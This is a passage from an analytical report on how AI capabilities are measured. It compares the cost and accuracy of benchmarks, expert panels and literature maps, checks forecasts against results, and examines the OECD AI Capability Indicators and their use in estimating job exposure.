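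Espinal Maya also found that the scores had a correlation of up to 0.86 with existing indices of AI exposure. The scores therefore resemble other estimates, one set of which came from GPT-4, but none of the comparisons used results from giving AI the tasks. A model's knowledge of AI may also be out of date, because it comes largely from texts written before its training ended.

### Building a benchmark and using it again

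Short test questions are fairly cheap to write. *A2RBench* (2026) estimates $8–12 for a school maths problem like those in GSM8K. For a visual puzzle like those in ARC, it estimates $25–50, assuming an expert paid $50 an hour needs 30 to 60 minutes. The designers of these two benchmarks have not disclosed what they spent.

Benchmarks of realistic work are much more expensive. According to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), each task in the programming benchmark FrontierCode took software maintainers over 40 hours, or $2,000 at the same hourly rate. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations, cost about $566,000. It gives this estimate low-to-medium confidence and calls it a likely lower bound. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation and five reviews of each task, at 109 minutes per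 review. That comes to about 12,000 hours in total and $429 per task.

An expert rating is not obviously cheaper than a benchmark task. AIFS paid EUR 40 per answer, so 12 experts would receive EUR 480 for rating AI on one question once. For a similar amount, a ministry could get a task that it can give to every new model.

Automation makes building a benchmark much cheaper. *MMBench-Live* (2026) replaces a set of 6,000 questions about images in one to two hours for about $30. Doing this by hand would take one or two months and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. People who checked samples found that 96% of the new answers were correct, which implies about 240 wrong answers in the full set. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* describes synthetic questions that cover 43 occupations and cost less than $1,000 in total. But when a language model writes the tasks for an occupation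 such as nursing, gaps in the model's knowledge may lead it to omit parts of the job, which would make the benchmark less valid.

Checking remains a large part of the work. The automated pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* used 69% of its tokens on checks and the resulting corrections. For *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), 32 students spent 455 hours over two and a half months on cases that automatic checks had not settled. Pay and model fees came to only about $5,600, partly because some students were volunteers.

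Published costs can also omit discarded work. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI agents that search for information and write reports, and its 144 cases cost $1,611 in model fees. That figure covers only the 48 starting topics in the final version, out of an original 240. At the same rate, all 240 would have cost about $8,000.

Running a system on the finished benchmark costs between $30 and $307, not counting the scoring. Longer jobs cost more. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each of 240 projects, so a full run could cost up to $36,000 before anyone has judged the results.

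Comparing AI with people makes a benchmark more expensive to build. Paying 1,000 adults $20 each to take a one-hour test would cost $20,000, and nurses or engineers would expect more. But people's abilities change slowly, so the designers can use the results for years. AIFS avoided this expense by using tests that people had already taken, including the Survey of Adult Skills. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part in the survey's first cycle, far more than most benchmark designers could afford to test.

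All these benchmarks use tasks done on a computer. A test of lifting patients also needs a robot, a room and somebody to put everything back after each attempt, so it would probably cost much more to build and run.

### Labelling the literature

Fang and colleagues don't say what their map cost, but we can make a rough estimate. Three models each processed 31,505 papers, for a total of 94,515 readings. If each reading involved 15,000 tokens of input, including the instructions, and 1,000 of output, the total at the prices in *FinInteract* would be about $540 with GPT-5-mini and $2,700 with the larger GPT-5 ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). The fourth model, which settled 8,583 difficult papers, would add around $300 at GPT-5's price. The models that Fang and colleagues used had different prices, and long reasoning before each answer could more than double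 the bill, but the total would still be in the thousands of dollars.

The people probably cost more. Ten research assistants searched 50 years of psychological literature to define the categories. If each worked for a month (160 hours) at $25 an hour, their work would have cost $40,000. Two experts checked 50 papers, which would have taken them only 25 hours in total if each spent 15 minutes per paper.

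A more thorough check costs more than the labelling. For a map of research on AI and music, *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026) had two people independently label samples of 403 and 500 papers, and found that the model's labels were about 94% accurate. At 15 minutes per paper, the two people would need around 450 hours between them, which would cost $22,600 at $50 an hour. The Fudan team would have to pay about $75,000 for two experts to read 3,000 papers, which is enough papers to rule out even a 0.1% rate of false labels on creativity.

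A ministry that wants ratings would also have to pay someone to read the papers. Reading the 2,149 papers on planning alone, at an hour each, would take one specialist more than a year.

### Keeping the ratings current

Suppose a ministry wants to rate AI on 1,000 office tasks twice a year for three years. The table uses the experts' terms from the O\*NET example. The benchmark's assumed costs are $429 to build each task, as in the estimate for GDPval, and $2 per task to run one AI system. Human scoring takes a professional 109 minutes and costs $86 per answer.

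| Method | First round | Each later round | All six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of 12 experts | EUR 96,000 | EUR 96,000 | EUR 576,000 |
| Benchmark, automatic scoring | $431,000 | $2,000 | $441,000 |
| Benchmark, human scoring | $517,000 | $88,000 | $957,000 |

A benchmark therefore becomes cheaper than surveying experts within three years if a computer can score it. If people have to score it, each new round costs nearly as much as asking the experts again. The ministry would also have to spend another $429,000 on new tasks if the benchmark became too easy after three rounds, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about six months.

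Expert surveys can reuse the same questions, but the answers go out of date. AIFS considered collecting ratings every two to five years and concluded that even this would be very difficult with a large group. It also found that keeping a small group involved took much more time and money than expected.

Sometimes the evidence changes before a survey is over. On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a new Anthropic model to the relevant benchmark on 8 May, while the survey was open. Early and late respondents therefore had different evidence.

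Once a benchmark exists, testers can often run a new model on it within days of its release. Spending more can't make a literature map that current, because the labelling models can't process a study until researchers have finished and published it.

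## Do the methods agree when they rate the same thing?

A rating is more credible when a second method gives the same result, especially if the two methods make their errors independently.

Suppose an expert panel and a benchmark are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions about what AI can do. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64/68 ≈ 94% of the time. But if the experts repeat the benchmark's results, the two always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. The table adds a case between these two.

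| Share of questions on which experts copy the benchmark | How often the two agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

Experts get much of their knowledge of AI from benchmarks, so closer agreement between expert ratings and benchmark results can be weaker evidence that either is valid. AIFS's experts remarked that the literacy questions they were rating resembled SQuAD, a well-known set of reading questions for testing AI. Comparisons are most useful when one side could not have known the other's answers.

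### Experts and GPT-3.5 on the same science questions

AIFS compared expert ratings with test results on the same questions. In 2022, its 12 regular experts and 33 new participants rated AI on 20 PISA science questions. The following year, the team had researchers run GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on PISA questions, including 16 of those 20.

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 correctly, as Staneva reports. If we count an average rating above 50% as a "yes", the results were:

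| | GPT-3.5 was right | GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts said yes | 11 | 2 |
| Experts said no | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, and Staneva concludes that they can correctly assess current AI even though they are often unsure. This conclusion is generous, because answering "yes" to every question would have been right 12 times. Three "no" ratings placed at random would also have matched at least two of the model's four failures about 14% of the time. However, the experts' three mistakes were all on questions with middling ratings (47%, 55% and 62%), so they were not confident in any of their wrong answers.

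Both groups were also less confident about harder questions, which roughly matched GPT-3.5's results. The model solved every question at the two lowest difficulty levels but fewer at the higher ones, so the groups' confidence of about 75% on the easy questions was too low. The comparison can't show which group was better, because one more correct answer would have raised the model's score by six percentage points, about as much as the gap between the groups.

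How hard a question is for people does not always predict how hard it is for a model, though. *Can Generative AI and ChatGPT Outperform Humans on Cognitive-Demanding Problem-Solving Tasks* compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with American pupils on national science tests. Pupils needed more ability to answer the more demanding questions, but the models' results did not depend significantly on how demanding the questions were, except in the youngest of three age groups. An expert who assumes that questions hard for pupils are also hard for AI may therefore be wrong about some tests, even if the assumption holds for PISA.

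Two features of the AIFS comparison also make it harder to interpret. All 20 questions came from sets that PISA had already published, so GPT-3.5 may have seen the answers in training, which would make it look more capable than it was. But the experts were rating a system that developers could first adapt to the test, while GPT-3.5 was a general model, so the system the experts had in mind might have answered questions that GPT-3.5 failed.

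### Reading and mathematics

The OECD also compared the models with 15-year-old students in all three PISA subjects. The reading and science scores come from its *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and the mathematics scores from its *Putting AI to the test* (2023). The table shows these scores beside the experts' earlier ratings of AI on the adult skills test.

| | Experts' rating of AI, adult test | Average adult | GPT-3.5, PISA | GPT-4, PISA | Average student |
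|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80% | 50% | 73% | 85% | below both models |
| Mathematics | 66% | 57% | 35% | 40% | 51% |
| Science | no adult test | no adult test | 66% | 84% | below both models |

The tests differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but we can see whether AI did better or worse than people. In reading, the experts rated AI well above the average adult, and both models did better than the average student. In mathematics, the experts rated AI somewhat above the average adult, but both models did clearly worse than the average student.

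The likely reason is that the experts disagreed about whether to rate narrow systems or a general one. GPT-4, a general model that nobody had prepared for the test, scored 40%. The headline figure of two thirds was therefore too high for the general models of the time, although it may have been fair for the purpose-built systems some experts had in mind.

Direct scores vary too. Schleicher reports in *ChatGPT and PISA* that ChatGPT could answer 28% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in March 2022, while *Putting AI to the test* gives 35% for November. ChatGPT was not yet public in March, so he may mean an earlier version of the model. Anyone checking an expert rating against GPT-3.5's score first has to find out which version answered which questions.

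### Forecasts that have come due

A forecast is a good test of expert judgement because experts can't copy a result that doesn't exist yet. But forecasting differs slightly from rating, since an expert may know exactly what AI can do today and still misjudge how fast it will improve.

In the 2016 pilot, three of the 11 experts also predicted how AI would do on the adult skills test in 2026. The OECD has published enough figures to assess their literacy predictions at the halfway point.

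| Literacy questions | Rating in 2016 | Rating in 2021 | 2016 forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 80% |

If progress had followed a straight line, AI would have reached about 70% at level 3 and 50% at level 4 by 2021. The experts rated it on schedule at level 3 and well ahead at level 4, though level 4 had only ten questions, so the lead amounts to two questions. This is a weak check, because it compares opinions with later opinions, and all three forecasters were also on the 2021 panel.

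The numeracy forecasts mainly show how much such forecasts depend on who makes them. The three forecasters were among the most sceptical in the group about numeracy. They predicted that AI would solve 40% of the hardest questions in 2026, less than the full panel thought it could already solve in 2016.

In 2021, the new panel of 11 predicted that AI would solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the four mathematics specialists who joined in 2022 expected the same for numeracy. This forecast now looks better than the one from 2016, since models have solved far harder mathematics. Running a current model on the whole adult test would show whether it can also answer every question that uses a map or picture.

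The Forecasting Research Institute has firmer evidence, because it compared forecasts with published results. In 2022, it ran a tournament for 169 people, including specialists in subjects such as AI and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what AI achieved by mid-2025.

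| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated all four AI results, the specialists by less. The same people expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. However, the four AI results are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how fast language models would improve would have been wrong about all of them.

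Specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters on the 38 questions with known answers, which covered AI and other subjects such as climate and weapons. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining opinions, but it was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

One-year forecasts have done much better. In a survey that opened in late 2024, 421 people predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

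| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |

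The forecasters were mostly junior people whom the organisers had reached through social media and a newsletter, not a selected expert panel. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Only one of the five forecasts was too high, although one might expect such a group to be too optimistic about AI.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it seems, because most forecasters had to predict a rise from 24% rather than from 2%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened and jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 forecasters made their predictions after that announcement.

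Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the one overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores on SWE-bench Verified to about 80%, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes a similar overestimate: forecasters expected 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. In both cases, the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark as well as AI.

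The forecasters were less accurate about what AI would do outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, but they overlooked that it could also reach that level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Unlike predicting a benchmark score from past scores, predicting this required understanding what a model could do for a particular kind of user.

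Longer forecasts are still too low, since AI has already passed the FrontierMath score that the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel expected by 2030.

### Do indices of job exposure agree?

Many more comparisons exist for occupational exposure, which is usually an estimate of how much of a job AI could do or speed up. Researchers have built exposure indices from experts' labels, patents, benchmarks, language models' ratings and records of how people use chatbots. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these indices and found that they agree that high-wage jobs are the most exposed. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the pattern is real, because patents and language models have different weaknesses and are unlikely to produce the same pattern by mistake.

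The methods agree less closely on particular jobs. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) cite another review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions. Their own study shows the source of some of these contradictions. They had seven language models rate every task in O\*NET and compared the ratings with the most widely used index, which Eloundou and colleagues made with GPT-4 in 2023. They also compared both with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

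| Indices compared across occupations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings and the new ratings, fitted to Claude use | 0.85 |
| New ratings, fitted to Claude use, and Claude use | 0.69 |
| New ratings, not fitted, and Claude use | 0.66 |
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings and Claude use | 0.64 |

The two sets of model ratings agree with each other more than either agrees with records of actual use. Language models may share some errors, which could explain this, but the ratings and the records also measure different things. The models estimate what AI could do, while the records show what people have tried with one company's product, Claude. A lawyer who uses a specialised legal service, for example, doesn't appear in those records.

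Even the correlation of 0.64 is partly a result of how Anthropic's measure is defined. The measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4 had rated it as at least partly exposed in 2023. If people use Claude for a task that GPT-4 rated as not exposed, the measure is still zero, so it can't show where GPT-4's ratings were too low.

In Mouchel and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings put a task with recorded use above one without 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Among tasks that passed GPT-4's filter, GPT-4's figure fell to 54%, compared with 64–67% for the new ratings. Most of the apparent agreement between GPT-4 and actual use therefore came from the filter.

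They also ran a check without any data from Anthropic, using Tomlinson and colleagues' division of tasks into physical and non-physical. A good index should give non-physical tasks higher scores, and the new ratings did so in 87–92% of pairs, compared with 82% for GPT-4's. But GPT-5 made this division and people then checked it, so the evaluation of language models' ratings still relied partly on another language model.

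### From capability to job

All these indices rate jobs, so two of them can agree about AI and disagree about accountants. In the scheme that Eloundou and colleagues introduced, a task gets a score of 1 if a general AI system could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It gets 0 if AI could not. Tasks that would also need extra software or the ability to process images get a score of δ, normally ½. Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its share of working time, so

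exposure = share of time on tasks scored 1 + δ × share of time on tasks scored δ

Suppose an office worker spends 30% of her time on tasks of the first kind and 50% on tasks that would need new software. Her job's exposure is 0.3 if δ is 0, 0.55 if δ is ½ and 0.8 if δ is 1. No experiment can determine which value is right, because δ is how much credit to give AI for software nobody has built yet. The table shows how many million American workers are in jobs with exposure above 0.5.

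| δ | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

GPT-4's ratings produce the lowest worker count when δ is 0 and the highest when δ is 1. The newer models judged that AI could help directly about as often as GPT-4 did, or more often. They differed from GPT-4 mainly on the tasks that would need something extra, which made up 41% of all tasks in GPT-4's ratings and 12–24% in theirs. A ministry that saw only the worker counts could easily mistake this difference for a disagreement about what AI can do.

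The instructions mattered as much as they had for AIFS's experts. In the long version, the seven models received recent news and research and facts about the workplace, and were told to split each task into steps and judge it by the step that takes most of the time. In the short version, they received only the job, the task and the definitions. With δ at ½ and no fitting to Claude use, 69 million workers were above the threshold under the short instructions and 39 million under the long ones. The long instructions mostly lowered the scores and did not make the models better overall at ranking tasks by use.

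A high correlation can also hide large differences for individual jobs. GPT-4's ratings and the fitted ones correlate at 0.85, but the exposure of general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and that of paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. For someone planning medical training, the change for paediatricians matters much more than the correlation.

### Typical errors and missing checks

Experts seem better at judging which tasks are harder for AI than at judging the level it has reached. When they forecast several years ahead, they usually underestimated that level. Language models have a similar weakness as raters. They rank tasks fairly consistently, but the levels they assign change with the instructions. Usage records tend to understate what AI can do, since a task may be missing only because nobody has tried it on that platform. Most of these comparisons treated benchmark results as correct,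 so they can reveal little about the benchmarks' own errors, except where a faulty test such as SWE-bench Verified made a forecast look less accurate than it was.

Almost no such comparison has included literature synthesis. Elliott's ratings did not predict how fast AI's language capabilities would advance, but that tests them only as forecasts. To test whether they were accurate for the year they covered, researchers would have to ask experts to rate AI in that year on the same scale, or run the systems from his articles on new level 4 tasks.

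We also have no machine results to compare with AIFS's ratings of practical work, such as moving a paralysed patient or giving a chemical wave. The experts' record on school science is weak evidence of how well they judge robots. The same is true of most social abilities, for which few tests exist. Expert ratings are most useful for abilities that have no tests, but without tests we can't check whether the ratings are right.

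Organisers could avoid this by collecting ratings before a test appears. If a laboratory is building a benchmark for lifting patients, a panel could rate the tasks now and keep its ratings sealed until the first robots have tried the tasks.

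## How have the three methods been combined?

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which AIFS released in June 2025, combine all three methods. Experts wrote a scale for each capability, searched benchmarks, competitions and research papers for evidence of what AI could do, and relied on their own judgement where they found no tests.

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the nine five-level scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD wanted each level to mark a change that people outside the field could understand, rather than a small gain in test scores.

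| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems; benchmarks cover only the lower levels |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with each question rated by demand |
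| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, literature, a survey and ChatGPT's judgements |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, all at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that this is an indirect result of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what was still difficult for it on the upper ones. A 3 for language and a 3 for vision therefore don't mean that AI is equally close to people in both, and the descriptions of the levels are more informative than the numbers.

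### From evidence to a level

The vision experts had one of the most systematic procedures. They took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, choosing mainly those that did their job fairly robustly, and rated each on the scale. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. The experts also rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. About a third of these were at level 2 and only a few at level 4.

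The OECD describes the applications and the component abilities as converging evidence for a rating of 3. But the three sources for the component abilities overlap, because ChatGPT was trained on much the same computer vision literature that the experts read.

For metacognition, the experts used benchmarks that test skills such as telling which information is needed to answer a question. They estimated how much metacognition each question demands and compared these estimates with the models' results, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their 18 scales.

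However, the examples for the metacognition levels can mislead. At level 1, a robot has to work out how long it needs to make a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, including getting the ingredients. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to Jason. The scale rates how well a system monitors its own thinking, so the robot's cooking skill doesn't count. But AI agents could already do most simple computer tasks by the end of 2025, and a reader who went by the examples would think agents were close to level 5.

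Where no tests exist, the experts relied on their own judgement to decide what belongs at each level. The manipulation scale places unloading a dishwasher at level 4 and helping a person get dressed at level 5, but the OECD found no benchmark that covers either level comprehensively. The order seems reasonable, but nobody has checked it by giving robots both tasks.

Social interaction has few benchmarks at any level, so the experts analysed well-known systems on seven dimensions, including social memory, identity and social perception. They rated both ChatGPT and Sony's social robot AIBO at level 2. ChatGPT had a good social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was much worse at solving social problems.

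One of the examples at level 4 is noticing that a student is disengaged. A ministry that found no benchmark for this can still learn that experts consider it two levels beyond the AI of 2024, though that is still an opinion.

### The language scale in full

Language has far more tests than most of the other capabilities, so it shows what the method can do under good conditions. The language scale has six dimensions: the meaning and style of the language, the modalities a system handles (such as speech and text), the number of languages it handles, and its ability to use knowledge, to reason and to learn.

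| Level | What AI can do | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in text in a single language, using rules written by people | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language in the best-resourced languages, handles two modalities and solves basic problems with knowledge from one collection of texts | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right, draws on many collections of texts, reasons to some extent and handles most modalities and a variety of languages; developers improve it by further training | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
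| 4 | Interprets context, analyses complex subjects with knowledge on the scale of the web, handles all modalities and very diverse languages, including some with few texts, and learns continuously | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, combines up-to-the-minute knowledge with critical thinking, learns any language from little data and never stops learning | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

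There are thousands of language tests. Researchers usually divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, including translation and question answering. The experts sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. AI's current results on these tests often corresponded to one of the levels. A test can later move to a different level, because researchers make their tests harder as AI improves.

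The experts placed the best language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, just inside level 3. These models had most of the abilities described at that level, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn after training. The experts rated Apple's assistant Siri a low level 2.

Even in language, the tests don't fully cover the upper levels. Levels 4 and 5 differ from level 3 partly in continuous learning, but none of their typical tasks requires it. A model can hold a good conversation or describe a video without learning anything from it. To judge continuous learning, the experts had to consider how the systems were built.

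The rating also depends on how strictly we read the scale. The *Overview* requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, and GPT-4o reached level 3 by this rule. The chapter on the framework says that AI rated at a level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. GPT-4o's poor reasoning would have kept it at level 2 under this stricter rule.

### What the OECD and its reviewers found wanting

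In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the indicators. Some assessed the whole framework, and others assessed individual scales in their own field. The OECD acknowledges limitations that the reviewers raised and says it still has to add capabilities, use benchmarks more consistently, deal with systems made up of several AI agents and resolve overlaps between the scales. It also notes that language and vision have had decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments.

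Another problem is that the scales don't all compare AI with the same people. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as a human. In manipulation it means working as well as a skilled human, and in creativity it means matching world-class creators, for example by writing an international bestseller. Ordinary creative ability is at level 4, and hardly anyone would reach level 5, so "human level" is a much higher standard for creativity than for vision.

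The experts also disagreed about how hard it would be to stop language models from making things up. The knowledge scale places a solution to this problem at level 5, but on the metacognition scale a system should be able to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise these levels. Until it does, the same improvement in AI could raise one rating and leave another unchanged.

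Another problem is that the best ratings belong to different systems. The 3 for creativity came from Google's AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in games, while language models were typically at level 2. In problem solving, specialised planning programs reached level 2, while the OECD put language models at level 1 because they were unreliable. The nine ratings therefore describe the state of the field, as the OECD intended, but no single system had all of them. Elliott's review of robots and language systems had the same problem.

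### Do the ratings still stand?

The ratings were seven months old when the OECD published them and two years old by December 2026. Many of the AI developments since the ratings were made concern the weaknesses that kept language models at the bottom of level 3.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reviewed evidence up to October 2025. By then, AI had made gains in mathematics and science and matched human performance on a translation benchmark for widely spoken languages. But it still made things up, lagged behind people in continual learning, and reasoned much worse in languages with few texts.

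The language rating should probably return to level 4 if AI has to meet only most aspects of a level, but it should stay at 3 if AI has to meet all of them. Current models can draw on the web to analyse complex subjects, and they can hold long conversations in many languages. However, they are weaker in languages with few texts, and they don't generally go on learning from experience as people do.

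The level 2 rating for problem solving is harder to defend. At level 3, AI solves problems in mathematics, science, medicine or engineering described in everyday terms, like the word problems in exams. Leading systems now pass medical licensing exams and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Level 3 also includes social and ethical reasoning, for which there is less evidence, but AI surely has most of what the level describes. In late 2024, the experts still considered language models too brittle for level 3, even after trying a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Language models have therefore probably risen at least two levels on this scale in two years.

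Level 4, however, requires AI to build rapport with people, learn from past experience and notice which problem needs solving in a complicated social situation, and a proof of a famous theorem is not evidence of any of these abilities.

### What became of the next steps?

The OECD announced four next steps in June 2025, each of which would draw on the three methods in a different way.

| Step | Planned for | Benchmarks | Experts | Literature |
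|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | Early 2026 | New results on tests already linked to the scales | Check the new ratings | Source of new tests |
| Anticipating breakthroughs | 2026 | None | Judge which capabilities may soon advance | Research plans |
| Expert survey | Monthly from 2026 | None | Judge abilities without public tests | None |
| New tests and competitions | Workshop in 2026, development from 2027 | Tests for levels that lack them | Choose the levels | Available ways of testing |

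The survey would follow the model of the University of Chicago's panel of economists, who regularly give their views on statements about the economy. AIFS's experience suggests that the OECD would struggle to find enough panel members. For the work on breakthroughs, the experts could also use a yearly literature map to see which neglected capabilities were attracting more research. The new tests would need some easy tasks as well as hard ones to avoid a floor effect.

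The updates appear to be behind schedule. In early 2026, the OECD was still asking outsiders for benchmarks and research syntheses in its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which listed updating the indicators as one of the project's two priorities for the year. Hobbs and colleagues used the 2024 ratings as their starting point in February. In September, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), described the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The OECD had promised a first full version after it collected feedback and worked out an update procedure.

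No new ratings, monthly survey results or test workshop seem to have become public by December 2026. The OECD may be working on all of them, and test development was not due to start before 2027.

The other priority for 2026, linking the indicators to jobs, progressed faster. The OECD introduced a database of AI's implications for occupations at a conference on 1 April, and the exposure measure followed in May. The OECD therefore applied the 2024 ratings to the whole labour market before replacing them.

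### From ratings to jobs

In 2025, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a plan for the exposure measure. People who know a sample of jobs would judge the capability levels those jobs require, and AI tools and statistical methods would extend their judgements to the occupations in O\*NET. The capability gap is the difference between the required levels and AI's ratings. If the gap is small, AI is close to having the abilities the job requires, so the job is more exposed.

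The resulting index covers roughly 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's trade-press article *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the gap for office and administrative workers has effectively closed. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* reports that the gap is largest for community and social service occupations, at 6.4, and is 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations. The OECD designed the measure to look 5 to 10 years ahead, but stresses that the effects on jobs will also depend on adoption, regulation and what societies choose to do with AI.

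An error in a rating affects some jobs and leaves others untouched. A simple version of the calculation, which may differ in detail from the OECD's, adds up the levels that AI still lacks:

gap = max(0, r₁ − a₁) + max(0, r₂ − a₂) + … + max(0, r₉ − a₉)

Here r is the level the job requires on a scale, and a is AI's rating. The "max" means that AI gets no credit for exceeding the level the job requires.

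One of a teacher's tasks is to adapt lessons to the needs and interests of different pupils. The OECD tentatively judged that this requires level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction. The table shows the gap between these requirements and AI's 2024 ratings, and what the gap would be if AI were rated one level higher in language and problem solving.

| | Language | Problem solving | Social interaction | Gap |
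|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required for the task | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| AI, 2024 ratings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| AI, two ratings one level higher | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |

An imaginary clerk needs only level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two. The clerk's gap is zero with either set of ratings, so it stays the same if the OECD has underestimated AI. An overestimate would matter, because the gap would be 1 if AI were really at level 2 in language. Ratings that are too low therefore make demanding jobs look safer than they are, while overestimates can also make simple jobs look too exposed.

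These errors probably add up, because a new generation of models tends to improve several cognitive abilities at once. If three ratings are each one level too low, the simple formula overstates the gap by 3 for a job that requires more than AI's rated level on all three scales, which is nearly half the gap of 6.4 for social service occupations. Overlaps between the scales have a similar effect. Level 4 of problem solving also requires social skills, so AI's weakness with people can widen the gap on two scales.

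InvestmentNews also reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work, to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management and the life sciences. AI has probably already risen by a level in problem solving since November 2024, and perhaps in language too, so some of these jobs may be more exposed now than the index indicates.

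The closed gap for clerical work is based on ratings of separate systems. Our clerk needs level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving, and no single system had both in 2024. The level 2 rating belonged to planning programs, which can't write a letter, so someone would first have had to connect one to a language model. Today's language models probably have both levels, so the conclusion that AI is close to clerical work may now be right.

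The OECD could show how much the index depends on each rating by changing one rating at a time, first up a level and then down a level, and recalculating. With nine scales, that would take only 18 calculations. A planner would then see which occupations stay near the top or bottom despite these changes, and which move a lot because of a single disputed rating.

### From benchmark scores to risk

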